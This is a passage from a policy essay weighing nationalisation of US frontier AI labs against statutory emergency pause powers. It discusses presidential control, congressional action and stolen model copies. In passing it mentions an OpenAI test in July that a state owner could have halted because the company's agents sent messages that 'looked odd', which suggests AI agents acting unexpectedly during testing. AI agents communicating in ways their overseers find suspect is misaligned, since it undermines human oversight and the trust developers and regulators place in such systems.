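The clearest benefit of nationalisation would be the government's greater authority over developers. To stop OpenAI's test in July, a commerce secretary with the FRONTIER Act's emergency power would have had to argue that the company's agents threatened a catastrophe. A government that owned OpenAI could have stopped the test because the agents' messages looked odd. It could also have moved staff from building the next model to studying what had gone wrong, which a blocking order cannot easily do. Congress could get part of this benefit more easily by lowering the threshold for short pauses.

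Ownership would do nothing about stolen or published copies of a model.

How nationalisation would affect the willingness to restrain AI depends on who is president. If Trump's government had owned Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026, he could have overruled their calls for a slower pace, and their voluntary pauses might never have happened. A president who feared AI more than losing to China could use ownership to stop every American frontier project at once, but a law passed by Congress could do the same. Since he would normally need Congress to approve a takeover, nationalisation is unlikely to get round a Congress that refuses to act.
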